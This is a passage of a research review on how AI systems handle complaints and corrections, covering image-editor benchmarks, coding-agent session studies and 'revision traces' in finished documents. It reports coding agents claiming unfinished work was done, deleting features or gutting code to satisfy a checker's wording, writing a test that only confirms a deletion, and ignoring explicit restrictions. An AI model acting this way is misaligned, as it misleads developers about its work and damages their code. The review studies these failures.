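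The colour results make the inference plausible. NegT2IBench uses ten colours, so if the models had ignored the colour word and chosen evenly, "a non-red cup" would have produced a red cup about one time in ten. The actual failure rate for prompts with a single forbidden colour was 69%. Some of those pictures must have failed for other reasons, such as a missing cup, but when the prompt asked for a colour, only 15% failed at all. If other faults were no more common with forbidden colours, more than half of the pictures had the forbidden colour or something close to it. Real cups don't come in ten equally common colours, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

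T2I-NSI compares prompts that request a concept with prompts that forbid it, so it can't show whether "without a lamp" produces more lamps than saying nothing about lamps. Testing this directly would need a third prompt that doesn't mention the colour or object, which Elfatairy and colleagues leave for future work.

The cause is probably the training data. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so the word "lamp" mostly appears alongside lamps. If that is right, the best wording depends on whether the system redraws the picture or edits it. For a redraw, the description should leave out lamps and say what is on the desk, as in "a desk with only an open notebook on it". For an edit, the instruction has to name the lamp to identify what to remove. Some generators also have a *negative prompt*, a separate field that steers the image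 away from whatever is listed there, so the main prompt doesn't need a "no" or "without".

### Keeping the rest of the picture intact

A repair should remove the lamp and leave the window and notebook unchanged. Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 test whether image editors can change one thing without damaging others. They give an editor a series of requests and apply each one to the result of the last. Even after a failed edit, the next request is usually for something new, such as "Make the hiker smile", so the benchmarks don't measure how editors respond to complaints.

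*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) uses the longest chains, with ten requests each. Its benchmark, LME-Bench, has 100 of these chains, each with six local changes and four changes to the whole picture, such as a new style. GPT-4o judged every result. A chain counts as successful at a given point only if every edit so far has followed its instruction and stayed consistent with the previous picture. It counts as collapsed once two pictures in a row are visibly degraded.

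| Editor | First 3 edits all successful | All 10 edits successful | Collapsed by edit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 56% | 0% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 95% | 15% | 61% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 92% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 3% | 55% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 82% | 1% | 69% |

OpenAI's editor improved from 1% to 96% between its 2025 and 2026 versions, so the best current models have largely solved this benchmark. The open models usually manage three edits but rarely ten.

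Misreading probably doesn't explain most of the decline in the open models. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly told editors to "Make everything unchanged", the picture still drifted a little further from the original each time. They attribute this to the editors being trained only on clean pictures, never on their own slightly damaged output. When they trained the three open editors on such output, the share of chains with ten successful edits rose to between 38% and 52%, and the share that collapsed fell to 4% or less. The instructions were the same, but the editors had become better at working on imperfect pictures, as we would expect under the third view if the problem lay in making the edit.

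Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACEdit* that such damage is hard to measure when an edit changes the whole picture. If a photograph becomes a painting, for example, nobody can easily separate unwanted changes from required ones. Their benchmark, EdiVal-10, uses only local edits, ten in a row on each of 252 photographs. A vision-language model rated the final pictures from 1 to 5. FLUX.2-klein-9B scored 3.3 for following instructions and 3.0 for leaving everything else alone. After Dorfman and colleagues trained it on chains of its own edits, preservation rose to 3.9, while instruction following barely changed, at 3.4.

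Removing objects, as the lamp complaint requires, can cause the same damage. In one example, Dorfman and colleagues had editors remove ten objects from a garage, one at a time. By the end, every method they compared with their own had visibly damaged the walls or other surroundings. A user who complains about one unwanted object after another could therefore end up with a worse picture even if the editor removes each of them.

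In another test, the editor received the original photograph as well as its latest version. Preservation improved from 3.9 to 4.1, but instruction following fell from 3.4 to 2.8 because the editor undid some of its earlier changes, such as turning a yellow stool back to blue. Gumaan's small language models similarly tended to repeat a failed command that was still in their context. In both cases, a model can revert to an old version in its input even when the instruction is clear.

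The best models look worse in the eight-edit chains of MTEdit's benchmark. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model score each result out of 10 for following the instruction and for consistency with the original picture. Once either score fell below 6, they gave all later edits in that chain zero. At the eighth edit, Nano Banana Pro averaged 8.8 for following the instruction and 7.5 for consistency, while GPT Image 2 averaged 7.1 and 5.8. LME-Bench compares each picture with the previous one, so it may miss a slow drift that a comparison with the original reveals.

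The two benchmarks' results differ even more for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. In MTEdit's benchmark, it averaged 6.9 out of 10 for following the eighth instruction, so at least 69 of the 100 chains must have got through the first seven edits without failing. In LME-Bench, only 8% of its chains were still successful after eight edits. The edits, judges and pass marks all differ, so an editor's success rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

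Some of MTEdit's shorter chains are closer to ordinary follow-ups. The first request names what to change, and later ones briefly adjust how strong the change should be. As with text, a message such as "a bit less" may be a correction or a new wish.

### Feedback from a critic that can see the picture

Feedback from a critic model that points out faults in a picture is closer to a complaint. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026), a generator draws a picture and a vision-language model, the critic, compares it with the request. The critic then writes an instruction and decides whether to continue from the latest picture, go back to the previous one, start again or stop. An editing model carries out the instruction.

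The researchers compared editing pictures using a critic's feedback with drawing several pictures independently and choosing the best, using the same number of calls to the image models. On prompts that combined seven concepts, feedback raised the share of fully correct pictures from 50% to 64% for Qwen-Image, from 55% to 64% for Nano Banana and from 51% to 59% for GPT-Image-1. Editors can therefore make many repairs when the feedback tells them what to change. But the critic also asks for additions, so not every instruction corrects a mistake.

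In one of the paper's examples, the request was for a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest. The critic's first instruction was to make the flamingo more "animated", and the editor made the picture look like a cartoon. The critic then went back to the previous picture and changed the instruction to a lively flamingo that spreads its wings and dances, which the editor drew. This resembles Schegloff's third-position repairs, because the critic reworded its instruction after the editor's response showed the misreading. The case favours the view that the complaint was misread, since the editor was able to draw the flamingo.

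In another example of literal compliance, a system was removing objects from a scene one by one, and the editor removed a small wooden ladder but left its shadow. The critic flagged the shadow, and a second model rewrote the instruction to cover both the ladder and its shadow, which worked. With this kind of feedback, GPT-Image-1.5 cleared 43 of 56 scenes without a fault at any step. When the system instead chose the best of four attempts at each step, it cleared 36.

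Jaiswal and colleagues describe two ways in which their method fails:

- **The critic is wrong.** It overlooks an error or asks for changes to a correct picture. In one case, the checking model failed to notice that a giraffe wasn't heart-shaped, as the request required.
- **The editor can't make the change.** The instruction is clear, but the picture doesn't change as requested. In one case, the editor was unable to put a carrot in front of a pine tree.

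The second failure is direct evidence for the view that a system can have the right instruction and still be unable to carry it out. The first is a failure to find the error. None of the three views quite describes it, because the critic looks for faults itself instead of interpreting a complaint. A user who asks "Why is there a lamp?" has already found the error for the system.

The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurs, but a comparison of critics is some evidence that diagnosis matters. With the same image models, success on a sample of prompts was 66% with a small open critic, 70% with the usual one and 74% with a stronger Gemini model. Better feedback removed some errors, but about a quarter of the prompts still failed with the best critic.

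### What users say about ChatGPT's edits

In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to design posters, once with ChatGPT and once with a tool the researchers had built. In interviews afterwards, ten participants described ChatGPT's revisions as unpredictable. Five said it ignored targeted instructions, four said it changed things they wanted to keep, and four said they had to describe the whole picture again. One participant had learned to add "do not change the previous elements, only add".

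These are people's recollections of revising a picture, and the revisions included new wishes as well as complaints. The recollections also don't show why an instruction was ignored. ChatGPT may have misunderstood it, passed it on badly, or understood it but failed to make the edit. Unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture fit the third explanation better, especially since image editors can damage a picture even when told to leave it alone.

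The researchers' own tool used the same OpenAI image models as ChatGPT, so comparing the two helps a little to separate these possibilities. The user describes a change in a sentence, which the tool turns into a set of named choices, such as a cow's role in the poster. The user then picks or edits an option for each. Participants needed fewer revision requests per idea with this tool, 1.6 on average compared with 2.9 in ChatGPT, and eleven said it made revising easier or gave them more control. Some of ChatGPT's trouble may therefore have come from working out what the user meant, although the two tools differed in many other ways.

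Four participants said that the pictures didn't always match the options they had selected. They had approved an explicit statement of the change, so a misreading is less likely. It is more likely that the instruction to the image model was badly written or that the image model couldn't make the edit.

### An experiment with the lamp

None of these image studies varies the user's mood while keeping the information the same, so they don't test whether models respond to displeasure. They also rarely record what the language model passed to the image model after a complaint. An experiment could vary the mood and record what was passed, using a set of pictures that each contain one unwanted object.

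The researchers would send a complaint about each picture and save the instruction that the language model writes. The same image model would then make two edits, one from that instruction and one from an instruction written by a person who knows what needs to change. If only the person's version works, the language model either misread the complaint or worded the instruction badly. Asking it what the user wants would help to show which. If both versions fail, the image model probably can't make the edit.

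The image model could also redraw each scene from two descriptions, one that says "no lamp" and one that doesn't mention lamps. If the first produces more lamps, naming the lamp helps bring it back.

To test whether the model is reacting to displeasure, the researchers would send the same complaint in a calm and an angry version, and include some complaints about lamps that aren't in the picture. A model that checks the picture would reply that there is no lamp and leave the desk unchanged. A model that is only reacting to the user's displeasure would apologise and change something anyway, probably more often when the complaint is angry.

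## Code: whether agents remove the fault or only meet the wording of the complaint

A developer can test a repair by running the program, but the test can pass for the wrong reason. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, can remove an error message by repairing the faulty function or by deleting the feature that used it. Researchers can learn what developers complain about from logs of real sessions, but they can see more clearly how agents remove faults by planting the faults themselves.

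### Complaints in real sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents and agreed to share the logs. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages. A language model picked out the messages that pushed back against the agent's work and sorted them into three groups:

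- **Corrections** supply missing information or redirect the agent. One developer pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
- **Rejections** refuse or undo the work. One developer reversed the agent's changes and asked for a completely different approach.
- **Failure reports** tell the agent that its output doesn't work. After an agent announced a successful fix, one developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

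In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. These rates are approximate because a model labelled the messages. On 100 test messages, its labels matched those of human experts in 79 cases on whether the message was pushback, and in 67 on the exact label. The "corrections" include changes of plan, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so the total mixes complaints about faulty work with new requirements.

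Some of the objections resemble repairs between people. One developer asked an agent to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent started running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word, much as callers to the Italian railway phone line did to correct the system.

In one of the least successful sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter even though the user corrected it, without checking its assumptions before each edit. Someone watching an animation can see that the movement is wrong but often can't tell which line of code controls it, so the agent has to find that line. This agent seems to have understood the complaint but failed to find the source, which suggests that it couldn't carry out the repair.

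### What provokes the complaints

*SWE-chat* shows how often developers object, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what they object to. Of the second study's 20,574 sessions, 5,785 come from an earlier version of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible objections to something the agent had done, then in a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

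An episode can belong to more than one of the categories in this table.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or restriction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming that it was finished | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
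| Ran a faulty command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% |

The categories mostly describe the behaviour that led to a complaint, not how the agent responded to it. Misreading was common, but in 44% of misreadings the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly, so the developer had to ask how to reach the next page.

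The researchers attributed 74% of the broken restrictions to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. They used this label for cases without a more specific cause, so it doesn't explain why the agent failed. They attributed only 4% of all episodes to lost context, which suggests that forgetting plays a small part, although they couldn't determine the cause in 27% of cases.

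Two individual episodes give more evidence about the three explanations. In the first, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took this as a request to remove the landscape format, switched the slides to 4:3 and announced that it had fixed the problem. The developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape, so the agent had clearly misread the question. Like "Why is there a lamp?", it could be a complaint or a request for an explanation.

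In the second episode, an agent setting up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user accounts. The developer complained furiously, but the agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again. The developer had described the damage explicitly, so the agent is unlikely to have misread the complaint. The agent probably didn't foresee what its new changes would do, which again points to a failure in carrying out the repair. It might also have rushed to placate an angry user, but the log isn't enough to tell whether a calm complaint would have worked better.

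Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback in nearly half of turns. One episode can contain several complaints, and Tang and colleagues required stronger evidence, but a gap this large shows that the rate depends heavily on what counts as a complaint.

For 91% of the episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible solution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91%, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The study counts a problem only if the developer objected to it. It therefore leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so the 3% figure doesn't show that agents rarely notice their own mistakes.

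Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Broken restrictions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach made up a smaller one. Broken restrictions gained share both in code editors and on the command line. The rise in inaccurate self-reports was not statistically significant in either setting alone, so it may partly reflect the spread of command-line agents, which misreport their work more often. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than respect for a developer's restrictions or honest reporting.

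### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) provides the clearest controlled evidence of literal compliance. Wynter planted 31 faults in 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), each of which added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Most of the faults broke a project rule that isn't evident from the code, such as a ban on console output in certain files or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Five other pull requests had no fault.

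Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups:

- **Agent alone.** The agent had to review the changes against the project's conventions, fix any problems that the pull request introduced, and keep its edits small.
- **Checker.** A commercial program called CodeAssure told the agent where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, without supplying the code.
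- **Checker with deletion check.** The program also objected if the agent removed a file that the pull request had added.

In both set-ups with the checker, the agent got a second attempt if problems remained. Wynter counted a fault as repaired only if the new code also compiled and kept its feature. The table shows results on the faulty pull requests, with 125 runs for each model in each set-up.

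| Model | Agent alone | Checker | Checker with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 32 repaired, 13 deleted the feature | 67 repaired, 19 deleted | 86 repaired, 7 deleted |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57 repaired, 31 deleted | 87 repaired, 29 deleted | 113 repaired, 2 deleted |
| Fable 5.1 | 56 repaired, 44 deleted | 106 repaired, 17 deleted | 116 repaired, 0 deleted |

Fable, the largest model, deleted the feature in 35% of its runs when working alone. This satisfied the wording of the instruction, because a pull request without the feature no longer introduces the problem. Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had depended only on whether the fault was gone.

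An agent working alone had a general instruction to look for problems rather than a complaint about a specific fault. The condition in the middle column is closer to a complaint because the checker identified each violation, but the agents still deleted the feature in 14% to 23% of runs.

The deletion check nearly eliminated these deletions. Once the checker objected to a deletion, the same models could usually rewrite the code and keep the feature, so inability doesn't explain most of the deletions. The agents seem to have treated the report of a violation as a condition to satisfy, without assuming that the developer also wanted to keep the feature, which favours the misreading view. But in one project, Fable may have deleted the feature because it couldn't make the repair. Nine of its rewrites there didn't compile, and the agents had no compiler to test them with. The deletion check raised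 the repair rate by 21 percentage points for Sonnet, 15 for Haiku and 8 for Fable, though Fable's increase could be due to chance.

The check also raised the average cost of a run by 13% to 42%, depending on the model, partly because more runs needed a second attempt. For Fable, the cost rose from $1.22 to $1.73. Still, Sonnet with the full checker cost less than Fable, a larger model, did alone ($0.17 per run compared with $0.91), and it repaired twice as many faults.

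The deletion check is another constraint that an agent can meet literally, because the check detects only missing or empty files. In 21 Python runs across all set-ups, the agent kept the file but removed the data-checking code that the pull request had added to it. This removed the forbidden link between two parts of the program, along with the feature.

An agent can also take a complaint too narrowly. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of its five runs with the full checker, though it fixed all four in every run without the checker. It could make the complete repair, but it treated the report as a full list of what was wrong. A person who points out one example of a mistake usually expects the listener to look for others.

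The five faultless pull requests test whether agents make changes when there is nothing to fix. Working alone, Sonnet edited the code in all 25 runs and Haiku in 16. Fable edited it in 20 runs and deleted the feature in the other 5. Nobody had expressed displeasure, although these edits look like appeasement. The instruction to fix any problems may have been enough to suggest that there were some. With the checker, which reported no problems, the agents changed nothing, but they had also been told to fix the reported problems rather than do a general review.

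Wynter works with the company that makes the checker, and the checker already had the project rules that the faults broke. The comparison therefore shows how much knowing the rules helps, not that this checker is better than others. The deletions by agents working alone don't depend on the checker, and a separate program written by the same team scored them.

### Leaving in place what should go

Agents can also delete too little. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied *deletion avoidance*, their term for a tendency to keep code that the edit should remove. They compared the models' patches, or sets of code changes, with the human developer's patch for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects.

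Their main measure is *deletion recall*, the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made:

$$R = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|}$$

Deletion recall is the share of the developer's deleted lines that the model also deletes. Suppose a developer repairs a chart program by deleting four lines that fit the axis to the data. A model deletes one of them and makes the other three run only for certain charts, so its recall is 25%. In a second task, the developer deletes one line and the model deletes the same one, for a recall of 100%. The average over the two tasks is 62.5%, even though the model made only two of the five deletions.

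On 197 tasks that five models from 2025 all solved, the models removed an average of 65.2% to 71.7% of the lines that the developers deleted in each task. Across all tasks combined, they removed only 45% to 52% of these lines. They edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that the developers deleted and the right function, class or module for 68% to 74%, so failing to find the right part of the program explains only some of the missed deletions.

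In 29% of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept the old logic and added a condition or a path around it, a pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues call *Guard-and-Go*. Such a patch isn't necessarily wrong, because a problem can have several good solutions and the reports in SWE-bench don't ask for deletions. But whoever maintains the program later has to work out whether it still needs both paths.

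To measure how much the tests miss, the researchers took 34 tasks that involved many deletions and added a check that the main unwanted code was gone. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 86 of 136 attempts, but only 57 of those also passed the new check.

### Whether models understand that they should delete

Ebrahimi and colleagues then removed most of the uncertainty about the task with CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks. In each, the model sees the whole file and a request to delete something, and doesn't need to add anything. The tasks are deliberately hard, with at least three places to cut. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 79% of tasks, while the weakest of the twelve models succeeded in 18%.

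The researchers made the request more precise in stages for five of the models. Explicitly telling them to delete the code and not work around it changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Pointing to the region helped a little. Giving the exact lines raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in about a fifth of tasks, mostly because it deleted more than the given lines or added new code.

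Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude from these results that deletion avoidance is "not a misreading of intent" and that models lack control over where a deletion ends. This favours the view that models understand the request but can't carry it out reliably. But the basic version of each task already asked for a deletion, so the extra instruction added little. The experiment doesn't show whether models recognise the need to delete when a problem report doesn't mention deletion.

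*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and remove obsolete code. The researchers took newer versions of 34 Python projects and put back old code that developers had since deleted, which made tests fail. The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, the researchers replaced the request to clean up old code with a general request to repair the program. The code was the same, but three models removed a much smaller share of what they should have. GPT-6.1 Sol's share fell from 69.5% to 37.2%, and the other two models' shares fell by 28 and 37 percentage points.

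The user's request therefore affects how much a model deletes. A model may treat removal as optional when asked to make something work, and as necessary when asked to clean up. Misreading can partly explain why models avoid deleting code in ordinary repairs, but CanItDelete shows that they also have a separate difficulty carrying out the deletion. Both benchmarks measure responses to requests, not to complaints about the model's own earlier work.

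Training may help models remove unwanted code. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 deletion examples to a small model's training data, making up 0.7% of the text. The model then left unwanted code behind in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%. About half of that improvement came from correct edits. In the other half, the model removed the unwanted code but damaged something else, usually by deleting too much.

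### Whether the two results conflict

Wynter's agents often deleted too much, while the models in SWE-bench usually deleted too little. These results are compatible because both groups could meet the visible requirement without making the repair the developer wanted. Deleting a file removes any rule violation in it, and a test of the program's behaviour passes if leftover unwanted code no longer affects the result.

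The age of the code may also matter. Little else can depend on a file that a pull request has just added, so deleting it is unlikely to break the program. Other parts of the program may rely on code that has been there for years, so an agent may keep that code behind a condition to avoid breaking them. Neither Wynter nor Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this explanation. The agents can't see the final tests in SWE-bench, so knowledge of those tests can't explain why they chose a detour. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that training on tests of behaviour doesn't correct the habit.

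A single model can miss required deletions in some tasks and damage something else in others. On CanItDelete, GPT-4.1 left code it should have deleted in 114 of 200 tasks, and in 14 others it made all the required deletions but damaged something else. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol missed deletions in far fewer tasks, 20, but the number in which it made them all and damaged something else rose to 32.

In one RepoClean task, a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method (a named piece of code that other code can call) and wrote a new one to support it. In another, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was absent. That test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed because it needed the deleted method.

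Kimi's test turned "clean up the old code" into the condition "this method must not exist". It could confirm that the agent had carried out its plan, but it couldn't show that the plan was wrong. This mistake has the same form as treating a complaint as a constraint, although it began when the agent misjudged the code, not the request. Such a test also leaves a record of the removal in the project, much as a comment about deleted code would.

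Partial repairs were also common. In 115 runs, the seven models broke something that had worked before. In 72 of these, they also fixed at least one of the failing test files, so a developer who checked only the original fault could have missed the new damage.

### Feedback that helps the agent find the fault

If agents fail because they can't find the fault, explaining it should help more than reporting again that something is wrong. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ConvCodeWorld* with older models on 1,140 Python problems. Each model could revise its program up to ten times. The feedback described faults in the model's own program, so the experiment measures how models respond to corrections.

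The feedback came from running tests or from GPT-4o playing either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly put the test results into words, while the expert explained what was wrong and how to fix it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the end. "Test results" here means results from the full set of tests. The expert's comments came without any test results.

| Model | First attempt | Test results | Test results and novice comments | Expert comments |
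|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 |

Code Llama, the weakest model, solved hardly any more problems when it saw which tests had failed, but almost three times as many when it saw an expert's explanation. It could often write the correct code once someone else had worked out what to change. GPT-4o, acting as the expert, had the unfair advantage of seeing a correct program while it wrote the explanations. Han and colleagues checked that it didn't give the code away, but the explanations still did part of the repair for Code Llama, as the suggested fixes did in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

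Feedback also has to address the actual fault. In Wynter's experiment, Haiku and Sonnet worked from comments by GitHub Copilot, an AI reviewer that had not received the projects' rules as custom instructions. Neither model repaired significantly more faults than it had alone. On the faultless pull requests, both models followed Copilot's comments and edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

Newer models still benefit from an outside review. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests how well models edit programs that build 3D objects in Blender, a graphics application. A typical instruction is to make a chair's backrest taller. The model must edit the code without seeing the object, and another model checks pictures from before and after the edit against a list of requirements.

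On 312 of these tasks, the researchers let the models revise their work for up to eight rounds. In the first set-up, the model saw pictures of its result and decided for itself whether to change anything. In the second, a separate reviewer, usually the smaller model GPT-6 Luna, looked at the pictures and listed which requirements the object met. In the third, the reviewer also described how the object differed from the request. In the fourth, the model that had edited the code gave this full feedback in a separate conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks where the final object met every requirement.

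| Model | First edit | Checks its own pictures | Reviewer, pass or fail only | Reviewer, full description | Same model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.0 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 37.2 |

Seeing the result helped, but an outside description helped more. Strong models averaged at most 0.6 rounds of revision after looking at their own pictures, compared with at least 2.7 when they had a reviewer. More reasoning didn't close the gap. At its best reasoning setting, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 74.7% on the first edit, compared with 85.6% with full feedback.

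The errors in the first edits also suggest that models don't generally misread instructions. The researchers sorted programs that didn't run by error message and had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the other failures, which came from many models. Misunderstood instructions accounted for only 7% to 11% of failures. The strongest models failed most often by writing code that ran but built the wrong shape, for example with one part colliding with another. These errors made up 39% of their failures, compared with 18% for the weakest models. The strongest models usually understood the request but didn't foresee what their code would produce, much like the agent that nearly deleted the user accounts a second time. The first edits respond to new requests, though, so the evidence on how models use corrections comes from the review rounds.

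The last column of the table complicates this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 did just as well with feedback from another copy of itself as with feedback from GPT-6 Luna, and much better than when it checked its own pictures. It could evidently find many of its errors, but less reliably while checking its own edit. The separate conversation may have helped by removing the code and reasoning behind the edit. The reviewer also wrote a list of requirements before judging the result, which may have made it more thorough. Weaker models gained less from reviewing themselves, and Qwen needed a stronger model to find its faults.

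## Documents and comments that mention what the user had removed

An agent can fix a mistake and still mention it in the finished work. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) retell a developer's cooking analogy for this habit in *Nothing to See Here*. A user asks an agent for tomato and eggs, and the agent adds Dongpo pork, a braised pork dish, without being asked. When the user objects, the agent removes the pork, but it titles the change "Tomato and Eggs (Without Dongpo Pork)" and adds comments explaining why the dish doesn't need pork. Anyone who sees only the title will wonder why it mentions pork.

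SteGriff's *Claude has no eggs in his pockets* describes how Claude wrote documentation for a web service and mentioned design ideas that the project had dropped. Claude wrote that there is no `IsIndicative` flag. It also wrote that an identifier is not part of the request body and cited "decision 3", apparently from a plan that readers of the documentation had never seen. The title comes from a family joke about a small boy who left a shop with a chocolate egg he hadn't paid for and announced, "I don't have any eggs in my pockets!"

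Zhang and colleagues use the term *revision trace* for a statement in the output that something was removed, excluded or replaced. They call the output that reaches the recipient the *deliverable*. In both examples the agent had removed the item, so an inability to make the repair doesn't explain the trace. The model may turn the complaint into a constraint, "contains no pork", and then state that it has met it. Or it may be telling the user what it changed, but in text that someone else will read.

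### Rules against such comments

Several makers of coding agents have written rules against this habit. nilenso's blog post *Weird system prompt artefacts* quotes one from Google's Gemini CLI: "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments." nilenso guesses that the model treats the code as another place to chat with the user, or that it learned the habit from tutorials in which a mentor addresses the reader. According to *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, Anthropic told its coding agent in early 2026 not to leave "removed" comments where it had deleted code.

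Anthropic also used to tell the agent to write no comments by default. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company dropped this rule for newer models because they are better at judging when a comment is useful. The rule covered comments in general, so dropping it doesn't show that newer models have stopped announcing removals. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 request for Claude Code to leave out "code obituary" comments, the request's term for comments that explain development history.

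The developers of Ruff, a tool that checks Python code, had already told agents not to narrate code in comments. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers now also tell agents to keep discarded alternatives and private drafting history out of public text.

vcs-python's *ai(rules[AGENTS]) add AI slop prevention standards* sets the most detailed rule, a "Published-Release Test". Before mentioning an old name, behaviour or bug, the agent has to ask whether users of the latest published release ever experienced it. If they didn't, the agent should put the history in the commit message (the note that developers attach to each change) and describe only the final state in the document. By this test, the title shouldn't mention the pork, and the documentation should mention the missing flag only if a published release once had it.

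SteGriff doubts that stern rules like these would help, because negative instructions work less well than positive ones and nobody can list every unwanted remark in advance. Image generators often draw what a prompt rules out, which gives some support to the claim about negative instructions. The rules show that the habit annoys developers, but not how common it is.

### Traces in public conversations

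Zhang and colleagues looked for revision traces in three public collections of conversations with AI assistants. The largest, WildChat, has about 3.2 million conversations. They used a keyword filter to select messages that asked for a change and a language model to check whether each one revised an earlier request. They then ran further checks for traces in the replies.

Of 26,753 revision requests, 2,363 (8.8%) led to replies that left a trace of the change. The rate depended mainly on the kind of revision. In WildChat, 36.8% of replies left a trace when the user withdrew something, compared with 5.4% when the user replaced one thing with another. The rate was 8.2% for a mixed group of other corrections, reformatting and additions. The model may mention withdrawals so often because, unlike replacements, they give it nothing new to write.

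Most of these traces were in the comments around the document, but some were in the document itself. One user asked for a letter of recommendation to be rewritten without the personal achievements. The new letter ended by saying that it now focused on competencies "without mentioning specific personal achievements". An employer could reasonably suspect that the candidate had none.

### A controlled test

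Public conversations can't show whether the withdrawal caused the trace, because no one knows what the model would have written without the withdrawal. Zhang and colleagues therefore built RevLeakBench, which has 100 tasks in which a model writes a document for a third person. The tasks cover five kinds of document, with 20 tasks for each: messages to coordinate plans, business briefs, summaries of documents that fall under disclosure policies, data analysis reports, and software texts such as issue comments.

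In one task, the user wants a Saturday schedule to send to Sam, who is planning a car route. The user adds a relative's fertility appointment, then writes, "Actually, don't mention that one." GLM-5.2 left the appointment out of the schedule but opened its reply by saying it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". GPT-5.5 said only that it would leave "that" off. If the user forwarded the replies unedited, Sam would learn about the appointment from GLM-5.2's reply but would learn only that something was missing from GPT-5.5's. When the user asked for the exclusion at the start, neither model mentioned the exclusion.

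In the benchmark, the user withdraws an item they had asked for, replaces it with another, or asks the model to remove something it had added itself. The first two are changes to the user's own request, so they don't measure how models respond to complaints about their work. The third is closer to the Dongpo pork example, although the model's addition in the benchmark broke no instruction.

Each task has a conversation track and an agent track. In the conversation track, the user pastes the source material into the chat. The assistant's earlier replies are fixed, and the model writes only the last one. In the agent track, the material sits in files that the model can search. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek-V4 models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, and treated the whole final reply as the deliverable. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, looked for traces. On a sample that two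 people labelled, its estimate of the overall rate was within one percentage point of theirs.

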